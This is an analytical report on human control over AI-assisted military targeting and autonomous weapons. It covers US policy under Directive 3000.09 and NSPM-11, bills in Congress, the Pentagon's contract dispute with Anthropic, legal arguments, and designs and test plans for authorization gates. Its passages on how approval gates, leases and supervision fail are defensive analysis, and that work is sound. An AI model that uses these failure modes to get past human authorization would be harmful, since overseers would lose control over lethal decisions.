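Witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions in which AI plays a part, Oliverio reports. The commission is a group of House members who hold hearings on human rights but can't write laws. The five witnesses at the Washington hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission put Abraham's article on Lavender in the record.

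No Pentagon official was on the witness list, but officials had already said that "humans make decisions" and that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. These statements do not address the witnesses' objection, because a person may have approved every strike in the war without having had the time or information to judge it.

Members of Congress have asked more specific questions. The National reported that 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what role AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked when the Pentagon would publish its investigation of the Minab strike.

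In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that militaries use such systems mainly for efficiency, to generate as many valuable targets as they can, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor also reports that former officials believe the systems largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If these officials are right, fixing faults in the software would not be enough.

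The Pentagon could answer much of this with data about refusals. Suppose reviewers approve 99 of every 100 proposed targets. If only one of the 100 is wrong, the reviewers may have made no mistakes. But if ten are wrong, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, they have approved at least nine wrong targets. The approval rate is informative only if someone also knows the error rate among the proposed targets, which is another reason to plant known errors or have a separate team recheck a random sample.

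The data should also include what happened after each refusal. If the major refuses a strike and the software sends it to a second officer who doesn't know she refused, one approval is enough, even if other officers have refused. Suppose each officer would refuse a particular bad target half the time. With one officer, the strike has a 50% chance of approval, but if it can go to three officers in turn, the chance rises to 87.5%. The gate could prevent this by attaching the major's refusal and her reasons to the proposal. It could also require new evidence before anyone else may approve it.

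The screen can discourage refusals too. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer will find approval easier. Designers could ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases. Reviewers would soon start pasting in the same sentence each time, but an inspector could see the repetition.

### Wrong targets without any software

People also attack the wrong targets when no software is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His men were 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to shoot, and they fired at the wrong location.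 Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos knew and trusted his men, and he could have refused. His several sources also agreed. But the snipers and the gunners may have been watching the same movement, and they were all expecting an enemy. If so, their agreement might have been little better evidence than a single report, as when the Patriot units near Karbala confirmed each other's mistake.

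The West Point results suggest that such mistakes are common even in easy conditions. The cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft in practice, with a clear view and no time limit. A human reviewer therefore catches the software's errors but also adds her own. To find out whether she improves the result, researchers would have to compare people alone, software alone and the two together on the same targets. The West Point experiment can't provide this comparison, because its "AI" was right or wrong at random.

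Ramos thinks software that combined his sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting software make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He argues that telling whether a figure in an upstairs window is hanging out laundry or preparing to fire requires judgement about intent and context, while AI only calculates probabilities from patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

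His own case is weak evidence that people judge such scenes better than machines, since he had the context and still got it wrong. It better supports keeping someone responsible. He recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. An officer who had spent four seconds approving a software recommendation could say the same, but she would know much less about why the attack had gone wrong.

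Ramos's suggestion points to a different use of targeting software, flagging reasons not to fire. For his platoon, it might have compared the aiming point with the last known positions of friendly troops. In Minab, it might have found the play area and the website. Automation bias would then make reviewers more likely to hold fire when a warning appeared, though they might look less carefully when none did.

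## Can limits set in advance stand in for a decision at the time?

Officers who approve targets in a hurry may add little judgement. They could instead spend a morning beforehand setting the limits within which a weapon may attack, and software would then apply those limits in seconds. Supporters say this keeps a human decision behind every attack. Critics reply that nobody can judge an attack before knowing what the target is and who is near it.

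### The argument for deciding early

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Commanders already make lawful decisions well before the effects occur.
2. People can examine a set of limits carefully, even when they could not examine each target.
3. Software can enforce those limits faster than a person could react.
4. Therefore, where nobody could decide on each attack in time, a careful decision about the limits can take its place.

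Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught international law at the US Naval War College, defend a legal version of this argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They accept that software is unlikely to make the value judgements that the law of war requires, but argue that people still make them at an earlier stage. Their example is a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 500 miles an hour, it could take four hours to arrive. But the missile flies to a place that somebody has already chosen, so the example supports deciding early to attack a known target, not leaving software to find one.

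The hardest judgement to make in advance is proportionality. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest giving the weapon a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in an intense war. If the fighting has died down and destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths, the commander should lower the limit, or not use the weapon if its limit is fixed.

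They compare these limits to rules of engagement. If an attack would exceed the limit, the weapon breaks off or refers the decision to a person. The commander must still decide whether the limits suit the place and the moment, and the legality of that decision depends on what she could reasonably expect. In their example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack still complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

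They also doubt that a person at the scene always does better. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

The argument also depends on either nothing important changing between the decision and the attack, or the limits detecting the change. Schmitt and Thurnher partly concede this. They write that the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's parameters, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable it generally is to use the weapon.

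Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that civilians will enter an empty area. The chance that it is still empty is 82% after ten minutes and 55% after thirty. If the area is twice as large and the chance of someone entering doubles to 4% each minute, the chance that it is still empty after thirty minutes falls to 29%. Israel's Harpy NG munition can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and at the original 2% rate, civilians would almost certainly enter the area in that time.

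### A directive borrowed from medicine

*Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, a document that would make early decisions more careful. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

Before signing the directive, a commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, until people could follow each step, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol, so that they stayed alert. The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. An authorization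 gate could enforce the parts that a machine can check.

A patient's consent is valid only if she had the relevant facts, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders. A commander given partial information to serve somebody's agenda could not be morally responsible for the choice. In Devitt's example, a commander would need to know that vision software may report 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck when the object is a cardboard cut-out. The figure describes how well the image fits the model, not the chance that a truck is there.

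Devitt acknowledges that care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a large body of research has found no link between them and better outcomes. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very hard. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. This reply is weak because circumstances can change while a weapon follows its instructions perfectly.

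The comparison has other problems. A care directive guides a relative or doctor, who can see what has changed and work out what the patient would have wanted. A weapon that is out of contact has nobody to do this. Patients also accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts them largely for other people. Devitt points out that commanders risk prosecution and lasting guilt. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not mean the people near the target have consented.

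Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified, the commander should have to set out the justification beforehand. Devitt does not argue that a directive makes such an attack acceptable. The requirement is sensible even for someone who thinks few attacks would meet it.

### Thirty minutes over a valley

Suppose the major signs a directive for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The directive allows it to attack armoured vehicles in one valley between 14:00 and 14:30. No civilians are in the valley at launch. At 14:10, jamming cuts the link, and families fleeing a nearby village begin to drive through the valley. Headquarters sees them on another camera but cannot contact the munition, which finds an armoured vehicle at 14:18.

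What happens next depends on the vehicle's surroundings and on which limits the designers included. The table compares three versions of the munition.

| What the munition finds at 14:18 | Limits on target type, area and time | The same, plus a limit of one visible civilian nearby | The same, plus a 30-second lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tank alone in a field | Attacks | Attacks | Holds fire |
| A tank beside four people on the road | Attacks | Holds fire | Holds fire |
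| A tank beside a barn where 30 people are sheltering | Attacks | Attacks, because the camera cannot see them | Holds fire |
| An armoured ambulance | Attacks | Attacks, unless the software recognises the markings | Holds fire |

The limit on visible civilians saves the people on the road, and software could apply it faster than the major could, but it does not protect the people in the barn. The lease protects everyone in the valley, but it gives up more than 19 of the 30 minutes and lets the lone tank escape, and that tank might go on to kill the major's own soldiers.

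Someone also needs to decide whether to renew a lease each time it comes due. If headquarters' software renews it automatically whenever the radio works, a renewal confirms only that the link is up, and it can happen without anybody having looked at the valley.

For Schmitt and Thurnher, the lawfulness of the attack beside the barn would depend mainly on what the major could reasonably expect at 14:00. A 30-minute permission might be reasonable if the village had been empty for weeks, but it would be much harder to defend if an evacuation had begun that morning. They also write that commanders who expect jamming should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement, so the major could not excuse herself by saying she had meant to keep watching.

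The major must also consider other weapons. The law requires an attacker to choose the feasible means likely to cause the least civilian harm without giving up military advantage. If a drone controlled through an optical fibre, with an operator watching until impact, could have done the same job, she should have used it.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that nobody can complete the legal checks for a weapon like this at launch. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one those findings describe. At 14:00 the major could judge that enemy tanks as a class are military targets, but she could not verify the vehicle that appeared at 14:18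 or weigh the harm to civilians around it, because nobody had found it yet.

The Danish and Norwegian military manuals support this reading. They require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to use the character of a zone to decide whether attacks there were lawful. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets. By the same reasoning, drawing a boundary around the valley does not make everything armoured inside it a lawful target.

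Sari's argument does not by itself make the munition unlawful, because software might carry out the remaining checks. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, describes the view that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a human to do it. If that view is right, whether the munition is lawful would depend partly on how well it can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier.

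According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. If the ICRC is right that the operator must do the verifying, and Sari is right that nobody can do it before the target is known, the major could not lawfully use this munition.

### Three roles for a person

Some defenders of meaningful human control give the human three roles. A *fail-safe actor* catches mistakes the machine's safeguards miss. An *accountability attractor* is someone a court can hold responsible if the weapon breaks the law. A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent rather than a machine decides to kill. The engineering designs support these roles to different degrees.

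| Role | Authorization gate | Lease | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe actor | Blocks only the mistakes its rules cover | Limits how long the weapon can act without a person | Gives a person time to notice a mistake |
| Accountability attractor | Records who signed | Records when permission was last renewed | Helps show whether she had time to review |
| Moral agency enactor | Can require her decision | Can require her to decide again | Can leave time for thought |

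The fail-safe role is the hardest to replace with limits. In tests, image software has mistaken turtles for rifles and school buses for ostriches. A person would notice such errors immediately, even if the software made fewer mistakes overall. A gate only compares records, so it might miss them. Once the munition loses its link, nobody can act as the fail-safe.

Another objection concerns the decision's moral role and would apply even to software that never made a mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful. The major decided that the weapon could kill the crews of armoured vehicles in the valley, but she did not decide whether to kill this particular crew. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that such a machine is no more disrespectful than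 a lion hunting its prey.

Burri's comparison between a lion and a machine leaves out the major, the person who chose to send the weapon. Artillery is a better test of Sparrow's argument. An officer who orders fire on an enemy trench usually doesn't know who is in it, and few people think she has failed to make a moral decision. A critic of the munition therefore has to explain why it is enough to approve fire on a trench but not to approve half an hour of attacks in a valley. One plausible answer is that the officer has evidence of soldiers in the trench now, whereas approving attacks in the valley means approving them against whoever turns up.

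DiNapoli offers another reason to want a person present. He imagines an autonomous drone following enemy fighters through a city. They turn into a quieter street, where the expected civilian deaths are no longer excessive, so the drone fires and kills several bystanders. The strike is lawful, but one block later it would have killed no bystanders, and a person might have waited. A designer could add a rule to wait whenever waiting has no downside, but somebody would have to think of each such rule beforehand.

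### Who answers for an outcome nobody foresaw?

A complete log would show that the major signed the directive, what limits she set, and when the link failed, but it would not settle whether she is to blame for deaths in the barn.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a human always remains accountable, because people programmed and launched the weapon. An operator commits a war crime by using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants where the two mix. A commander who ordered the attack, or who knew of it and failed to stop it, is also guilty. They would hold designers liable only for designing the weapon to commit a war crime.

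This covers reckless use, but not an attack in which everyone acted reasonably and the software failed unexpectedly. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. A soldier who knowingly shoots a tank crew after they surrender commits a war crime. If the munition kills the crew because its software cannot recognise surrender, there may be nobody to convict. The state could compensate the families without anyone having to prove fault, but critics reply that compensation does not carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction.

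Devitt makes reasonable foresight a condition of moral responsibility. Whether the major could have foreseen the deaths depends on how specifically they are described. She could not have known that 30 people would hide in that barn, but she could have known that civilians might enter during the half hour, that jamming might cut the link and that a camera cannot see through a roof. If the directive listed these risks and she signed it, it is fair to ask her to answer for the result. It would not be fair to blame her for the software confusing ambulances with troop carriers if the manufacturer knew about that failure and nobody told her.

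DiNapoli divides responsibility in a similar way. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat within a small area, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, or the real target wore no hat, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with the people who designed and tested it. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, the fault may lie with those who trained its operators. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need the test results, the training records and the image that the software misread, as well as the signed order.

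Without those records, the person who signed could become a scapegoat. Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the tendency to blame the human operator when a human-machine system fails. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the controls faced any known consequences. A targeting log should therefore record who chose and tested the default limits, as well as which officer accepted them.

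### Getting back into the loop

Jensen and Sharp expect states to use weapons that attack without human input, and they want commanders to be able to re-enter the decision when something unusual happens. Their example is a Soviet officer whose computer reported incoming American missiles and rated the warning as highly reliable. He didn't report an attack, and there were no missiles.

But the officer already had a place in the procedure, so a nuclear response did not proceed automatically while he thought. Someone re-entering an autonomous attack has to notice a problem and stop the attack while it is under way. Suppose the major is watching ten munitions and checks each video feed in turn for four seconds. Each feed then goes unwatched for 36 seconds before she returns to it. If a dive takes 20 seconds, a munition can begin and finish its attack without her seeing any of it.

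Re-entry is more practical for a series of attacks than for a single one. DiNapoli argues that a person supervising a swarm may be unable to check each drone in real time but can still correct the swarm after seeing what it has done. The correction protects only people the swarm has not yet attacked. Suppose the swarm attacks once a minute and the supervisor needs five minutes to establish that an attack was wrong. It will make several more attacks before she stops it. A rate limit that blocked each attack until she had reviewed the last would prevent these, but it would also slow the swarm to one attack every five minutes.

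People may hesitate to intervene even when they can. Jensen and Sharp expect officers to distrust their own judgement when it conflicts with a machine that is usually right, and Devitt adds that people who cannot keep up may hold back to avoid blame. Jensen and Sharp would penalise a wrongful override but not a justified one, however badly it turned out. This would work only if officers also faced consequences for letting a plainly wrong attack continue, because otherwise leaving the machine alone would be the safest choice for their careers.

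In the valley, the major can intervene only during the first ten minutes. According to the Lieber Institute's article, commanders who cannot at least turn a weapon off cannot be responsible when it goes wrong. By that reasoning, she could avoid responsibility by choosing a weapon she could not control. It makes more sense to hold her responsible for launching a munition when she knew she might lose contact with it.

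### Control that varies with the setting

A ship's gun and a strike near civilians may need different degrees of human control, just as they need different defaults. Several proposals vary the required control by target, place and duration.

The framework behind the three human roles requires a person to choose each target by default, though states could agree on exceptions. Supervision with a veto might be enough for weapons that only defend against incoming missiles and shells. For a planned strike, or in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, software could select the target if a person approved it before the attack. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control. Limits set before launch would be enough only if the time and area were so narrow that each choice of target could still be traced to a person. An officer firing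 a salvo at one particular line of tanks would meet that condition, but the munition in the valley would not.

Britain has rejected a similar kind of autonomy in practice. An early version of its Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode. This did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

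The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, the place and the duration, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. The munition would not meet the last condition at 14:10. The stricter framework resembles fail-closed software because it forbids any use that states have not agreed to allow. The ICRC's proposal is more like fail-open software, since it would allow any use it does not prohibit, subject to its limits.

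The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC also recommends combining limits on the weapon, controls on its surroundings and human supervision. But neither the study's categories nor the major's directive can establish how many minutes her judgement remains sound. Sari notes that a 2021 SIPRI study left open how far in advance someone may make a legal assessment, how long it remains valid after launch and whether anyone must update it.

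DiNapoli's version of meaningful human control is more permissive. He argues that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. He does not require the power to intervene in every attack, because armed forces already use weapons that don't allow this. People can exercise control when they design and test a system, operate it, or oversee it, and less control at one stage requires more at another.

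Designers can make up for a slow or distracted operator by doing more work in advance, but they cannot know facts that arise only later. Years of testing could show them how reliably the munition recognises a tank, but not whether a family would be beside the tank at 14:18.

DiNapoli's own illustration supports a stricter rule. A father walking in a park lets his four-year-old go ahead, even out of sight around a bend, because he has taught her to stay on the path. When they reach a busy road, he takes her hand. By the same reasoning, the munition needs closer control once civilians enter the valley. With the link down, nobody can provide that control, so the munition should stop attacking.

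## What do the rules require, and can compliance be tested?

Under US policy, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. This rule is the closest the policy comes to requiring a fail-closed design. Engineers can test much of the rule, but the policy's central requirement, human judgement, is much harder to test.

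### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the requirement is only to "allow" judgment, a weapon can meet it if an officer could have examined the target, even if she approved the strike after four seconds. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, but this too concerns their ability, not whether they used it in a given strike.

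The duty to stop or ask is more precise. Suppose a loitering munition has permission to attack in a valley until 14:30, and at 14:29:50 it detects a tank that would take 20 seconds to hit. The attack would end after the permission expires, so the munition must break off or request more time. If jamming has cut the link, it can only break off.

But the duty applies when a weapon can't stay within its limits, not whenever fresh permission is missing. A munition that detects a tank beside an occupied barn at 14:18 is still within its time and area limits. It would have to stop only if the commander had also set a limit on harm to civilians and the munition could detect that it was about to exceed that limit.

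The directive also requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Never engaging would be the simplest way to prevent mistakes, but the directive explicitly excludes "never engaging targets" as the goal. A gate that refused at the slightest doubt would therefore not be enough. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk.

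### Who has to approve a weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check the provisions for human judgement, the limits on attacks, the risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and the legal review. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

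The munition in the valley would need this review because it would be selecting the target, even though the major chose the type of tank, the place and the time. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but under the directive's definitions a type of tank is not a specific group.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs the review, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by delivering the weapon with the autonomous mode switched off. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the weapon has a mode "intended" to be autonomous. If the software could select targets but the manual forbids it, the manufacturer and the reviewers might disagree about whether autonomous use was intended.

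Supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from rapid or overwhelming attacks and target equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A counter-drone turret such as Bullfrog could qualify when firing at drones, but it would need the review if it also had an automatic mode for firing at people.

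Testers can check whether a weapon is "supervised", which means that its operators can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that fires before its crew can stop it might still qualify if one mistaken shot were acceptable, but that would be hard to argue near an airport. The Pentagon has to document why a weapon is exempt, and a measurement of how quickly ordinary crews can stop it would be good evidence.

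In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Very little is public about how often the review or the waiver is used. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on these waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory records a provision that gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Committee members could then ask questions, but the public might never learn of the waiver.

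### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version omits this clear design requirement for lost communications. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) nevertheless describes the update as a clarification rather than a substantial change. Human Rights Watch also found the two versions similar, but meant this as a criticism because many of the old weaknesses remained.

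Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends on what its designers intended. A drone built to search for new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review, and the officials may approve it. But a drone whose tracking software accidentally switches from one truck to another still counts as semi-autonomous, because nobody intended the drone to select a target.

Under the old rule, testers could cut a drone's communications link and fail it if its design let it attack a target nobody had chosen. They can still run the same trial, because the directive requires weapons to keep unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but they now have to decide how many such attacks are too many. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide still recommends, but does not require, something close to the old rule.

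### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year afterwards. CSIS notes that the directive never had a fixed revision schedule before.

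According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for autonomous weapons that respect the chain of command. An authorization gate would be one way to achieve this. But the Pentagon could also interpret "respect" as requiring only a commander's order to launch.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that an ally might restrict American bases or overflights after an autonomous weapon hit the wrong people. That would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such a strike. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including by software that recommends targets. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he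 also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without making it public, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The public therefore can't tell what, if anything, has changed, and can judge a weapon only against the January 2023 text.

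The Pentagon's plans to use more such weapons have moved ahead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November on a new headquarters for uncrewed forces, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The reported milestones include choosing a commander, creating career fields in robotics and consulting Congress, but not a date for new rules on testing or human control.

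### What Congress has proposed

If Congress put safeguards into law, the Pentagon could not revise them by itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in its version of the 2027 defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The rules would require fail-safes and a way to terminate an attack. The House committee's version would extend oversight to decision-support software, which the directive does not cover unless it is part of a weapon system.

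These requirements would leave designers a lot of choice. A fail-safe need not be fail-closed, since the safe response for a ship's gun may be to keep firing on its last valid permission. A button that ends an attack could meet a termination requirement even if it stopped working once the link failed. To make the requirement testable, the law or the Pentagon would need to specify how quickly the weapon must stop and what it must do when nobody can communicate with it.

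O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. Responsibility is easier to assign than control, because a law can make the major responsible for a munition she cannot stop. Senator Adam Schiff separately introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

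On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House had passed on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that both chambers had released versions that day and that differences remained.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in unmanned surface vessels. Its procurement and research titles list no general rule for autonomous weapons, though one could appear in a later title. The committees' safeguards were therefore still proposals and may not have survived the negotiations.

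### Limits set by contract

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit how the military uses it. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to agree to "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

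The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who sets the limits on using the models. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic maintained that it could refuse to supply them for some purposes, even lawful ones. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on 27 February as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

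There is a good case for the Pentagon's view. Voters can replace a government that misuses weapons, but not a company's management. A force with five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of rules, and a supplier able to switch off its model could disarm a unit during a battle.

Anthropic's position is also reasonable, because a manufacturer may know about failures that its customer hasn't seen. US law doesn't specify where in the targeting process a person must decide, so "any lawful use" leaves that central question unanswered.

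A contract is a weak substitute for an authorization gate. It can give a company grounds to complain or withdraw, but it can't stop a missile launch. The company may not even know that the military has connected its model to a weapon.

NSPM-11 strengthened the Pentagon's position. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, it requires contracts to prohibit suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy.

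The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that the restrictions extend to material changes to an AI system. This would help testers, because a supplier couldn't suddenly replace the model they had tested with a new version. But it could delay an urgent repair if approval took too long.

### Rules outside the United States

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The expert group whose chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was due to finish its work in time for a review conference in November 2026. To test a weapon against that phrase, engineers would need to know what kind of control each context requires.

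Britain's Ministry of Defence used a similar phrase in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper that required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. The major's half-hour permission for the valley might therefore satisfy the British policy, depending on the context, even though she could not intervene after the first ten minutes. As with the American standard, somebody would have to decide what was appropriate before anyone could test for compliance.

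### Turning the rules into tests

DoD Manual 5000.101, published in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. After a software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

They must also look for new *operating states*, such as "may fire" or "suspended". A change to the *state transition matrix*, the directive's term for a table of how a system can move between its states, may require new tests of the whole weapon. The rules for withdrawing and restoring permission fit this method well, since a simple gate with three states has six possible changes between them.

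| Change | When the gate should make it |
|---|---|
| May fire → suspended | When the link or a necessary sensor fails |
| May fire → withdrawn | When the major's withdrawal arrives |
| Suspended → withdrawn | When the major's withdrawal arrives |
| Suspended → may fire | After ten seconds of contact and a new answer from the major |
| Withdrawn → may fire | Never, unless she issues a new token |
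| Withdrawn → suspended | Never |

The last change can be dangerous even though the weapon can't fire in either state. Suppose the major withdraws permission, then the link fails and the gate moves from "withdrawn" to "suspended". When the link returns, the gate might treat her next routine message as renewed permission and let the weapon fire. Testers should therefore try to force the forbidden changes as well as check the permitted ones.

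A test plan could use the earlier examples of a 30-second lease, clocks that differ by up to one second, and eight drones that share four engagements.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | Break contact for 2 seconds, 45 seconds and an hour | No launch more than 31 seconds after the last renewal |
| Delay a withdrawal | Hold back the major's message while the link comes and goes | No launch more than 31 seconds after she withdraws permission |
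| Split the group | Separate the drones before and during attacks | Never more than four launches in total |
| Flood the reviewers | Raise nominations from 30 to 60 and then 120 an hour, with known errors among them | Reviewers catch an agreed share of the errors, and the software never approves an expired nomination |
| Break the gate | Crash it, fill its log and send commands through the maintenance port | No launch |
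| Offer valid targets | Provide proper permission and good evidence | The weapon fires in time in an agreed share of trials |

The final test is necessary because a gate that always refused would pass nearly all the others. For a ship's gun, the testers would need a different version of the plan that counts an unnecessary refusal as a serious failure. They should also let a team playing the enemy choose when to cut the link, because random breaks might seldom occur at the worst moment, just after headquarters has renewed the lease and just before the major changes her mind.

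For every change of permission, the gate should log the time, cause, evidence, and old and new states. The testers also need a separate recorder on the firing circuit to catch problems that the gate's log alone would not reveal. For example, if the log shows that permission ended at 14:08:20 but the recorder picks up a PERMIT signal at 14:08:24, either the gate's clock is wrong or a command reached the weapon by another route.

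### How much testing is enough?

A weapon that makes no unauthorized launches in 100 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials. Computers can simulate a gate that many times quickly, but flying thousands of missions with real radios and jammers would take far longer. Testers would therefore have to rely on simulation for much of the evidence and use flights to check that the simulation is realistic.

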